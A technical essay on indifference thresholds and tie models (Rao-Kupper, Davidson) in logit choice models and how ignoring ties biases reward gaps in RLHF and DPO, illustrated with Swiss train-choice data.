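# Indifference thresholds in logit choice models and the bias from ignoring them in reward models trained on near-tied preferences

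## How pairwise choices are turned into values

A logit choice model estimates how much people value things from the choices they make between them. Transport economists use logit models to work out what travellers would pay for a faster journey. AI developers use the same mathematics to turn human comparisons of chatbot replies into scores, and train language models to give replies that score well.

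An indifference threshold is a band of small differences that a person does not notice or does not think worth acting on. The standard logit model has no such band, so every difference in value, however slight, shifts the odds of a choice. Obermeyer, Treiber and Evangelinos (2015), in *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings*, found that estimates of the value of travellers' time are biased when a threshold exists and the analyst ignores it. Whether the reward scores used to train chatbots have a similar bias, and how developers should handle near-tied comparisons, depends on how these models turn choices into values.

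### Two near-ties

In one pair from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, a user asks a chatbot for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what sort of running the user has in mind. The other agrees to help and asks what sort of programme the user wants. The annotator preferred the first reply, but *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the pair as an example that people might well call equal. It cites figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models (networks that give each response a score) on the dataset. On average, the first reply scored 0.0027 higher than the second, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so some models must have ranked the pair one way and some the other.

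Suppose a Swiss commuter can choose between two trains that run equally often and require the same number of changes. One takes 31 minutes and costs 11.60 francs, and the other takes 29 minutes and costs 12.40 francs. The example is invented, but its times and fares are centred on the averages (30 minutes and 12 francs) in the survey that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, which recorded about 1,600 choices by some 180 people.

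In a forced choice, an annotator or commuter must pick one option, and the record holds one bit of information. An annotator with a slight preference, one who misread a word, and one who saw no difference and clicked on the left all leave the same record. The analyst can estimate the size of a difference only from the proportions over many choices. This requires an account of why people do not always choose the same way.

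### From value plus noise to the logit

Economists split the value a person acts on into two parts, U = V + ε. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (Train, 2009) describes V as the part the researcher knows up to some parameters, and ε as an unknown part the researcher treats as random. Mood, slips of attention, and unrecorded reasons can all go into ε. The person picks option 1 over option 2 when V₁ + ε₁ > V₂ + ε₂, or equivalently when ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ, where Δ = V₁ − V₂.

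Suppose that ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). For a given ε₁, the chance that option 1 wins is then exp(−e^(−ε₁−Δ)). Averaging this over all values of ε₁, with the substitution t = e^(−ε₁), leaves the integral of e^(−t(1 + e^(−Δ))) from zero to infinity, so that

P(option 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

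This is the binary logit, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Its use in economics goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Train recounts that McFadden later proved the converse, that the logit formula implies noise of this kind. Other kinds of noise give other curves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) treat these models as one family, in which the curve must rise with Δ and be symmetrical about zero, and the choice of curve is an assumption about noise.

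The statisticians Bradley and Terry had derived the same formula in 1952 from a different starting point. They gave each item i a positive strength p_i and assumed that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each p_i as e^(r_i) turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j).

Some numbers help here. In the simplest version of their model, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that each extra minute lowers the value of a train by 0.127 and each extra franc lowers it by 0.305, for a commuter of average income on a trip of average length. The faster train in the invented pair gains 0.254 for its two minutes and loses 0.244 for its 80 centimes. The gap is 0.010, and the model predicts that a shade over 50% of commuters will take it. Larger gaps look like this:

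| Gap Δ | Chance that the higher-valued option wins | Same gap in minutes | Same gap in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 7.9 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 23.6 | 9.84 |

### What an hour is worth

The gaps have no natural unit. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, points out that choice data determine only the product of each coefficient and a scale parameter, which shrinks as the noise grows. If commuters became twice as erratic, both train coefficients would halve even though nobody's tastes had changed. Gaps are therefore measured relative to the noise, and a gap of 1 may not mean the same thing in a model fitted to other people.

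A ratio of two coefficients avoids this problem because the scale cancels. Dividing 0.127 by 0.305 gives about 0.42 francs a minute, or 25 francs an hour. Economists call this the value of travel time savings, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour.

Governments use such values to decide which transport projects are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation first issued guidance on them in April 1997, and Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the current federal figures as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. In the studies that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, time savings make up 60 to 90% of a project's total benefits, and in one of those studies most of the benefit came from savings of only a few minutes per trip. A threshold would apply to small differences like these, so accounting for it could change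 a project's estimated benefits.

### The same model with a neural network inside

A reply about running has no ready-made list of attributes from which to build V. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that a language model's internal state after reading the prompt and the reply can serve as a list of features (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, compared with four attributes in the Swiss train model). If V is a weighted sum of these features, fitting it to human comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. In practice, developers train the whole network along with the weights, so the features change too and V is no longer a linear formula, but the choice model stays the same. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states that the Bradley-Terry reward model is a binary logit.

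For each pair, training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice. A transport economist who fits a logit to travellers' choices minimises the same quantity. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A single score from a reward model has no meaning by itself; the comparisons inform only the reward gaps, the differences between the scores of two responses.

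The loss is 0.69 when the reward gap is zero and 0.05 when the chosen reply leads by 3. Its steepness, which sets how strongly a training step widens the gap, falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the same range. A near-tied pair therefore has about ten times as strong an effect on the network as a clear win. If annotators labelled the running pair many times and split evenly, the opposing labels would cancel out and the gap would settle near zero. With one label per pair, the cancelling has to come from other pairs that the network treats as similar. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, and this also limits how far the network can memorize an arbitrary label.

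A small reward gap does not establish that two replies are equally good. Another example in Liu, Ge and Zhu is a question about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One reply lists themes from the book, while the other drifts into general remarks about poverty and homelessness. Few readers would call the two interchangeable, yet the average reward gap across the ten reward models was 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

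### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model to maximise the score of its replies minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from its original behaviour. The exact solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two replies were equally likely before training, the higher-scoring one then has a share σ(Δ/β) of their combined probability, where Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function.

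With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 gives a share of 88% to a reply that annotators would have preferred 55 times in 100. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in this way once a developer optimises hard against it. Such errors matter less in some uses, such as rejection sampling, where the developer generates several replies to a prompt and trains on those with the best scores. If the developer keeps a fixed number for each prompt, only the order of the scores matters, so an error that shrank every gap without reordering the replies would do no harm.

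Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. In the exact solution, training multiplies a reply's probability by e^(r/β), up to rescaling, so the reply's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every reply to that prompt. This term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the scaled log-ratios into the reward-model loss in place of scores and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In a small example by Rawat, DPO recovers every reward difference exactly, but the reward levels are off by 0.76 in one context and 0.10 in another.

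Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or its variants. The later stages of training now include reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, alongside RLHF and DPO, but preferences about style and manner still come from comparisons. DPO drops the reward model but keeps the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, so if that curve is wrong for near-tied pairs, DPO still has the error.

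### Noise is not a threshold

The standard model already treats near-ties as close to coin flips. It predicts that annotators will split almost evenly on the pair in the running example, and that the same annotator may well answer differently on another day. Liu, Ge and Zhu point to the many HH-RLHF pairs with reward gaps near zero as a sign that people often see two replies as tied. But Bradley-Terry models produced those gaps, and many would be near zero even if annotators' choices followed Bradley-Terry exactly, with no indifference threshold.

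A threshold adds a further assumption about how choices respond to small differences. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where an extra 0.1 of gap adds about 2.5 percentage points to the higher-valued option's chance of being chosen, compared with less than half a point at a gap of 3. If people have a threshold, their choices respond less, or not at all, to differences below it and normally only to differences above it. Obermeyer and colleagues model the threshold separately from the noise. They leave the noise term unchanged and first pass the time difference through a function that shrinks small values or sets them to zero.

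Suppose that commuters choosing between the two trains ignore any time difference under three minutes, while the price coefficient stays the same. The two minutes saved no longer offset the extra 80 centimes, so the share taking the faster train falls from 50% to 44%. A threshold on one attribute can therefore make a near-tie less even. If the threshold applied to the total difference in value instead, the commuters would be indifferent and would split 50-50 when forced to choose, almost exactly as the standard model predicts. Even the drop to 44% would be hard to detect, because it takes around 250 choices between these two trains before a six-point difference exceeds twice the sampling error.

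Even splits can also come from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues define the probability that a reward model estimates as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one reply to the other. If half of all annotators strongly want the chatbot to ask questions first and the other half strongly want it to start the job right away, the pooled share is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, though nobody is indifferent. Forced choices alone cannot distinguish this case from shared indifference. An "equal" button might, which is one reason researchers are interested in models that allow ties.

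The first question is whether people who compare chatbot replies respond less to small differences than a logit with no threshold predicts. If they do, the next questions are whether a reward model that ignores this gets its reward gaps wrong by enough to change what the trained language model writes, and whether a different model or way of labelling near-tied pairs would correct the error.

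## The mathematics of thresholds and ties

### Just noticeable differences

Suppose three trains cost the same and take 30, 32 and 34 minutes, and a commuter notices only differences of three minutes or more. The commuter is indifferent between the first and second trains and between the second and third, but prefers the first to the third. Standard utility theory rules this pattern out because it equates indifference with equal utility, so all three trains would have to have equal utility.

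In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) dropped the requirement that indifference be transitive. He set out axioms for preferences like the commuter's and showed that such preferences can be represented by a utility function and a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in utility that a person can detect. The person prefers A to B only if A's utility is higher by at least that amount. Luce let the just noticeable difference vary with the level of utility, whereas the models below hold it constant.

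The same pattern can occur in labels for chatbot replies. Suppose an annotator marks A and B as equal, B and C as equal, and A as better than C. No set of scores can give tied replies the same score and still put A above C, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with an indifference threshold of 1.5, reproduce all three labels. A declared tie is therefore evidence that the reward gap is small, and treating it as a gap of exactly zero leads to contradictions.

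### From a fixed threshold to tie probabilities

Luce's commuter gives the same answer every time. Glenn and David (1960) and Rao and Kupper (1967) added the noise of a choice model to the threshold. In both models, the person perceives the reward gap plus noise, Δ + ε₁ − ε₂. Option 1 wins if this sum is above the threshold, option 2 wins if it is below minus the threshold, and otherwise the result is a tie. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that the two models differ only in the distribution of ε₁ − ε₂, which is normal for Glenn and David and logistic for Rao and Kupper.

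Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace how Rao and Kupper got their formulas. The difference between two Gumbel noise terms follows the logistic distribution, whose density is ¼ sech²(y/2), a symmetrical bell curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 wins when this noise is greater than −Δ, so

P(1 wins) = ¼ ∫ sech²(y/2) dy, from −Δ to infinity.

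The integral of ¼ sech²(y/2) is ½ tanh(y/2), which equals σ(y) − ½, and the area comes to 1 − σ(−Δ) = σ(Δ). Rao and Kupper argued that some judges cannot detect small differences and that the model needs a "threshold of sensory perception". They raised the lower limit of the integral from −Δ to −Δ + log ν, with ν at least 1. The same calculation then gives

P(1 wins) = σ(Δ − log ν),

and, with the options swapped,

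P(2 wins) = σ(−Δ − log ν).

The area left over, between −Δ − log ν and −Δ + log ν, is the probability of a tie:

P(tie) = σ(Δ + log ν) − σ(Δ − log ν) = (ν² − 1) σ(Δ − log ν) σ(−Δ − log ν).

When ν is 1, the band has zero width and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The threshold applies to the perceived difference, which includes noise, so equally good replies do not always tie and unequal ones sometimes do.

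Cattelan's running example shows how well a single threshold can fit. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to compare every pair of six foreign universities and say which they would rather visit, or that they had no preference. A Glenn-David model puts London 0.43 above Paris, with a threshold of 0.153. It therefore predicts that 61% of students will choose London, 28% Paris and 11% neither. The actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

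Other pairs fit less well. The model predicts that 12% of students will have no preference between St. Gallen and Barcelona, and 12% between Milan and Barcelona, because both gaps are close to zero. The observed shares were 8% and 22%. Students may have disagreed more sharply about St. Gallen and Barcelona, but the model treats all disagreement as noise. Cattelan describes extensions in which the threshold varies between people or between pairs. The threshold approach also covers graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", with an extra threshold for each extra grade.

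### The same threshold in economics

Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, derived the Rao-Kupper threshold in a different way, by adding a "minimum perceivable difference" to the binary logit. In this model, people perceive two options as different only if their utilities differ by more than a positive constant δ. These utilities include the noise, so the probability that a person perceives option 1 as better is P(Δ + ε₁ − ε₂ > δ) = σ(Δ − δ). Setting δ = log ν gives the Rao-Kupper formula.

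The data differed, however. Krishnan tested the model on how travellers got to a commuter rail line between Lindenwold, New Jersey, and Philadelphia. A traveller who is indifferent between two ways of getting to the station still has to take one of them, so such data contain no declared ties. The same is true of forced choices between chatbot replies. The analyst then needs a further assumption about what indifferent people do. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that they pick either reply with equal probability, which means that option 1 is the recorded winner with probability

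½ σ(Δ − log ν) + ½ σ(Δ + log ν).

At a gap of 1 with ν = 3, this probability is 68%, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices therefore underestimates the gap. If indifferent annotators tend to choose the response on the left instead, the formula no longer holds.

With more than two options, a single person's choice can show the intransitive pattern in the train example. In 1984 Lioukas extended Krishnan's model to this case in *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice*, which derives the probabilities of transitive and intransitive choices under a multinomial logit and applies them to intercity travel in Greece. If three options have equal value, the threshold is log 3, and the Gumbel noise stays fixed while the person compares them, the intransitive pattern occurs about 16% of the time. All three pairs tie in another 23% of cases.

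### Davidson's alternative

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It gives each of the three outcomes a weight, and the probabilities are proportional to the weights:

- option 1 wins: e^(r₁)
- option 2 wins: e^(r₂)
- tie: 2ν √(e^(r₁) e^(r₂))

Dividing through by e^(r₁) gives

P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−Δ/2) / (1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2)).

The ν here is on a different scale from the one in the Rao-Kupper model, and ν = 0 gives Bradley-Terry.

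Davidson wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, a principle that Luce published in 1959, separately from the work on semiorders. It requires the odds of choosing one item over another to stay the same whatever other answers are on offer. For two replies, the ratio of the two win probabilities should be e^Δ whether or not there is an "equal" button. In Davidson's model it is, because the tie weight does not enter the ratio. In the Rao-Kupper model the ratio is

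e^Δ × (1 + ν e^Δ) / (ν + e^Δ),

which is larger than e^Δ whenever Δ is positive and ν is above 1. The weaker reply wins mostly by narrow perceived differences, and a band around zero removes a larger share of its wins than of the stronger reply's.

For a gap of 1, the stronger reply wins 73.1% of the time without ties and the weaker one 26.9%. For the same gap, in the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, the stronger reply wins with probability e/(e + 3) = 47.5% and the weaker one with probability 1/(1 + 3e) = 10.9%, which leaves 41.5% for ties. The stronger reply's win probability is 35% lower than without ties, and the weaker one's is 59% lower. In the Davidson model with ν = 1, the denominator is 1 + 0.368 + 1.213 = 2.581, so the stronger reply wins 38.7% of the time, the weaker one wins 14.3%, and 47.0% of comparisons are ties. Both win probabilities are 47% lower than without ties.

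| Gap Δ | Bradley-Terry: win / loss | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 / 50.0% | 25.0 / 50.0 / 25.0% | 25.0 / 50.0 / 25.0% |
| 1 | 73.1 / 26.9% | 47.5 / 41.5 / 10.9% | 38.7 / 47.0 / 14.3% |
| 3 | 95.3 / 4.7% | 87.0 / 11.4 / 1.6% | 66.8 / 29.8 / 3.3% |

Whether a developer can safely discard declared ties depends on which model annotators follow. If they follow Davidson's model, a Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the pairs with a winner still recovers the gap of 1, and discarding the ties only loses information. If they follow the Rao-Kupper model, the same procedure gives a gap of 1.47. In principle, a developer can use the labels to test which model is closer to the truth. For large gaps, the tie probability falls in proportion to e^(−Δ) under Rao-Kupper but only to e^(−Δ/2) under Davidson, so the models' predictions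 differ most in how often people declare ties between clearly unequal replies.

The two models also describe the annotator's decision differently. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model splits into two steps. The annotator first decides whether to name a winner, with probability cosh(Δ/2) / (cosh(Δ/2) + ν) of doing so, where cosh is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. If so, the annotator then picks the winner exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model does not split this way, because a single perceived difference determines both whether there is a winner and which reply it is.

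Davidson's model is also close to a common shortcut, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which applies both tie models to people's comparisons of chatbots, notes that earlier rankings used this shortcut. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) points out that if every item meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. In such a balanced tournament, the shortcut therefore gives the same order as Davidson's model, though the sizes of the gaps can differ. The 2019 paper also extends the model to choices among several items, in which any subset can tie for first place.

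### Choosing ν

In both models, ν determines how often two equally good replies tie. When Δ = 0, the tie rate is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) for Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) for Davidson. Chen and colleagues assume that equal items tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. They did not tune either value and expect tuning to improve their results.

A tie rate of one half for equally scored responses may be too high or too low for a given group of annotators. The fitted model for the Vienna students implies that equally attractive universities tie 12% of the time. A Rao-Kupper model with that tie rate has ν = 1.28 and a threshold of 0.24, less than a quarter of the threshold implied by a tie rate of one half, which is log 3, or 1.10. A developer whose data include declared ties can estimate ν together with the scores. If the scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, both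 models have concave log-likelihoods, so a search will not get stuck at a false optimum, but this is not guaranteed if a neural network produces the scores.

### Thresholds on single attributes

Obermeyer and colleagues place the threshold on travel time instead of on total utility. For two trains that differ by ΔT minutes and ΔC francs, their model of the value difference is

ΔV = β_T f(ΔT) + β_C ΔC,

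where β_T and β_C are the time and cost coefficients and f is a function that shrinks small time differences. They try three threshold functions, each with a width α that they estimate along with the coefficients:

- hard threshold: f(ΔT) = 0 if |ΔT| is below α, and otherwise |ΔT| − α with the sign of ΔT
- first soft threshold: f(ΔT) = ΔT − α tanh(ΔT/α)
- second soft threshold: f(ΔT) = ΔT × (1 − 1/√((ΔT/α)² + 1))

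With a width of five minutes, they convert actual time differences into the following effective ones.

| Actual difference | Hard | First soft form | Second soft form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 5.18 | 5.53 |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 15.00 | 15.15 |

The slope of the hard function jumps from zero to one at the threshold, which some estimation software cannot handle. The soft functions approximate it with a slope that starts at zero and rises smoothly towards one. All three functions subtract about five minutes from large differences, so the value of an hour approaches the ratio of the two coefficients only when the time saving is long. Obermeyer and colleagues also consider a power function, |ΔT| raised to an exponent above one, which also shrinks small differences relative to large ones. But its slope grows without limit,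 which implies that people become ever more sensitive to each extra minute.

An attribute threshold is applied before the noise is added, so the choice probability is still σ(ΔV) and the model has no tie outcome. A utility threshold is applied to the total utility difference after the noise is added, regardless of which attributes produced that difference. The earlier pair of trains, two minutes and 80 centimes apart, therefore remains a near-tie under a utility threshold, while a threshold on time favours the cheaper train.

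Attribute thresholds can also lead to cycles. Suppose three trains take 30, 34 and 38 minutes and cost 13.00, 12.50 and 12.00 francs, and there is a hard threshold of five minutes. The four-minute difference between neighbouring trains has no effect, so most commuters take the cheaper one. The eight-minute difference between the first and third trains counts as three minutes. With the coefficients from the Swiss survey, those three minutes are worth 0.38 in utility, more than the 0.31 for the extra franc. Most commuters therefore choose the second train over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third.

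No set of scores that gives each train a single number can reproduce that cycle. This is an obstacle for reward models, which score each response separately and then subtract. A developer can add a utility threshold to such a model by changing the training loss, but a threshold on an attribute such as tone or length requires a defined set of attributes and a model that looks at both responses together. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, a language model compares two texts and names a winner only on the qualities salient enough to mention. Each quality has its own tie parameter, and the fitted values span two orders of magnitude. These parameters do not measure thresholds of perception alone, because the language model may give no verdict on a quality that differs between the texts but is not salient.

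### Ties in the training loss

The training loss for a labelled pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of its label. For a pair with a winner, let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's. For a tie, the order of subtraction makes no difference. The Rao-Kupper losses are

win: −log σ(Δ − log ν)

tie: −log σ(Δ − log ν) − log σ(−Δ − log ν) − log(ν² − 1),

and the Davidson losses are

win: log(1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2))

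tie: log(1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2)) + Δ/2 − log 2ν.

The same formulas work for DPO, with β times the difference in log-ratios in place of Δ. Chen and colleagues note that the step from rewards to log-ratios does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, so it still holds when that model is replaced. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) derive the same Rao-Kupper losses for DPO in *TODO*, but they interpret the threshold partly as an allowance for noisy labels, which the Bradley-Terry noise term already provides.

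On a win, a training step widens the gap with a strength (the steepness of the loss) of σ(−Δ) under Bradley-Terry and σ(log ν − Δ) under Rao-Kupper. For a tie, the Rao-Kupper strength is σ(log ν − Δ) − σ(log ν + Δ), which is zero at a gap of zero and negative at positive gaps, so training brings the two scores together. The Davidson strength on a win is

(e^(−Δ) + ν e^(−Δ/2)) / (1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2)),

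and on a tie it is the same quantity minus one half. The table gives these strengths for ν = 3 (Rao-Kupper) and ν = 1 (Davidson). Positive numbers widen the gap and negative ones narrow it. In the Bradley-Terry tie column, a tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Gap Δ | Win: Bradley-Terry | Win: Rao-Kupper | Win: Davidson | Tie: Bradley-Terry, half-wins | Tie: Rao-Kupper | Tie: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
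| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

A tie label pulls the two scores together more strongly under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson at every gap above zero. As the gap grows, the size of the log-likelihood gradient approaches 1 under Rao-Kupper and one half under Davidson. If a network scores two replies 3 apart, the probability that an annotator declares them equal is 11% under Rao-Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

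The Bradley-Terry loss also narrows the gap on tied pairs when each reply gets half a win, as the half-win column shows. With these parameter values, it does so more strongly than Davidson's model. Chen and colleagues describe this narrowing as a mechanism that DPO lacks, which is true of DPO as developers usually run it, with one reply marked as the winner. At a gap of zero, DPO would then widen the gap with strength 0.50, even if the winner was picked at random. A fair test of a tie model should therefore compare it with half-win labels as well as with arbitrary winners or discarded ties.

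### A threshold on wins is a fixed margin

Developers sometimes add a margin to the reward-model loss so that the winner must lead by some amount before the loss becomes small. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues write the general form as −log σ(Δ − m), where m is the margin (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025). If m is the same for every pair, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper loss on wins, with m = log ν. A fixed margin of 1, which they use as a baseline, corresponds to ν = e and implies that annotators would call 46% of equally good pairs ties. Guo and colleagues' method is likewise DPO with a fixed margin when the data contain no ties.

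In DPO, the effect of a given margin depends on β. With β at 0.1 and a margin of log 3, the reward gap reaches the margin only when training has raised the odds of the preferred reply over the other by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The loss is then 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO's loss at the start of training.

The two losses are the same on wins, but training with a margin and no ties gives different estimates from a full threshold model. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 and label a pair with a true gap of 1 many times, training on all three outcomes recovers that gap. Dropping the ties but keeping the margin gives a gap of 2.35, because only the occasional win for the weaker reply then pulls the estimate down. Wins alone also cannot determine ν. A smaller ν lowers the loss on every win, so if ν were trained as well, it would fall to 1 and the margin would disappear.

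An adaptive margin varies from pair to pair. Chittepu and colleagues list methods that derive it from numerical ratings or from an existing reward model's scores. In their own method, annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger, and the gap between the replies in the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Amini and colleagues' DPO with an offset likewise requires the preferred reply to lead by more than a set amount.

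At a gap of zero, a fixed margin of log 3 raises the weight of every win from 0.50 to 0.75, even when the preference is slight. An adaptive margin could be near zero for a slight preference, leaving its weight at about 0.50, and 3 for a strong one, raising its weight to 0.95. Whether a slight preference deserves the extra weight depends on how the developer collected the label. In the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator who named a winner despite having an "equal" button must have perceived a difference larger than the threshold. In a forced choice, the annotator may have picked the winner at random. For such labels, Liu, Ge and Zhu derive a correction that acts as an adaptive margin, which is zero at a gap of zero and grows with the gap up to a limit.

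## What theory says happens when a threshold is ignored

Suppose annotators have a utility threshold and a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. The model has no tie outcome, so the developer must decide how to handle pairs that leave annotators indifferent. The developer can make annotators pick a winner, or let them declare ties and then either count each tie as half a win for each side or discard it. These three methods produce different reward gaps even with unlimited labels, and the biases described below are those that remain in that case.

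### Making indifferent annotators choose

If Rao-Kupper annotators break ties at random, each reply gets half of the tie probability on top of its own win probability. With x standing for e^Δ, the odds that reply 1 is the recorded winner come to

x (1 + ν² + 2νx) / (2ν + (1 + ν²)x).

A Bradley-Terry model reproduces these odds if its gap, Δ̂, equals their logarithm. This is Theorem 4.3 of Liu and colleagues:

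Δ̂ = Δ + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ))].

The logarithm on the right always has the opposite sign to Δ, so every gap shrinks. Near zero, the fitted gap is 4ν/(1 + ν)² times the true one. For large gaps, the e^(−Δ) terms vanish and the reduction levels off at log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)). With ν = 3, small gaps shrink by a quarter and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.77, and a true gap of 3 becomes 2.54.

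Liu and colleagues argue that the bias matters in practice because about 84% of the pairs in HH-RLHF have average reward gaps between −0.6 and 2.94. If ν were 3, a fitted gap of 0.6 would correspond to a true gap of 0.79, and 2.94 to 3.42. But the size of the bias depends heavily on ν. In this model, two equally good replies tie with probability t = (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), and the factor that scales small gaps, 4ν/(1 + ν)², equals 1 − t². A tie rate of one half shrinks small gaps by 25%, while the 12% rate implied by the model for the Vienna students shrinks them by 1.4%. If annotators are rarely indifferent, a developer who forces choices can therefore ignore the threshold.

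Counting a declared tie as half a win for each side gives the same bias. The loss on a tied pair is then

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ).

If a forced label for a tie is picked at random, the loss is −log σ(Δ) half the time and −log σ(−Δ) the other half, so its average equals the loss from labeling the tie ½. But the forced label is noisier. For two equally good replies, it (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) has a variance of ¼, while a label that can also be ½ has a variance of (1 − t)/4, where t is the tie rate. At a tie rate of one half, allowing ½ labels lets the developer estimate a small gap equally well with half as many comparisons.

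### Dropping the ties

If the developer discards declared ties, only the ratio of the two win probabilities matters. Under Rao-Kupper, the fitted gap is

Δ̂ = Δ + log[(1 + νe^Δ) / (ν + e^Δ)].

In this case, the fitted gaps are larger than the true gaps. Near zero, they are larger by a factor of 2ν/(1 + ν), which equals 1 + t, where t is the tie rate. With ν = 3, small gaps are inflated by half. The fitted gap never exceeds the true gap by more than log ν.

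Dropping ties is common in practice. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO and kept pairs in which annotators had marked one response as better or significantly better. In the graded version of the Rao-Kupper model, discarding "slightly better" pairs along with ties has the same effect as widening the threshold, so it inflates the remaining gaps further.

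At a low tie rate, such as t = 12%, forcing a choice shrinks small gaps by 1.4%, but dropping the ties inflates them by 12%.

### If annotators follow Davidson's model

Under Davidson's model, dropping the ties causes no bias. Splitting them gives

Δ̂ = log[(e^Δ + νe^(Δ/2)) / (1 + νe^(Δ/2))].

At ν = 1 this simplifies to Δ/2, so every gap is halved. For other values of ν, small gaps are multiplied by 1/(1 + ν), which equals 1 − t. For very large gaps, the fitted gap approaches Δ/2 − log ν, so the shortfall from the true gap has no upper limit, unlike under Rao-Kupper.

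| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: split | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: dropped | Davidson, ν = 1: split | Davidson, ν = 1: dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Factor for small gaps at tie rate t | 1 − t² | 1 + t | 1 − t | 1 |

The sign of the bias therefore depends on both how annotators produce ties and how the dataset handles them. Splitting ties shrinks the estimated gaps under both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Dropping ties inflates the gaps under Rao-Kupper but does not bias them under Davidson.

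The theory of chess ratings explains the exact halving. The Elo system counts a draw as half a win, and *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the model of draws that makes this rule a maximum-likelihood method. If d is the rating gap in logit units, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw must be σ(d)², σ(−d)² and 2σ(d)σ(−d), as if the players met in two Bradley-Terry games and drew unless one of them won both. This is Davidson's model with ν = 1 and Δ = 2d, so a developer who uses half-labels estimates d, which is half of Davidson's gap Δ.

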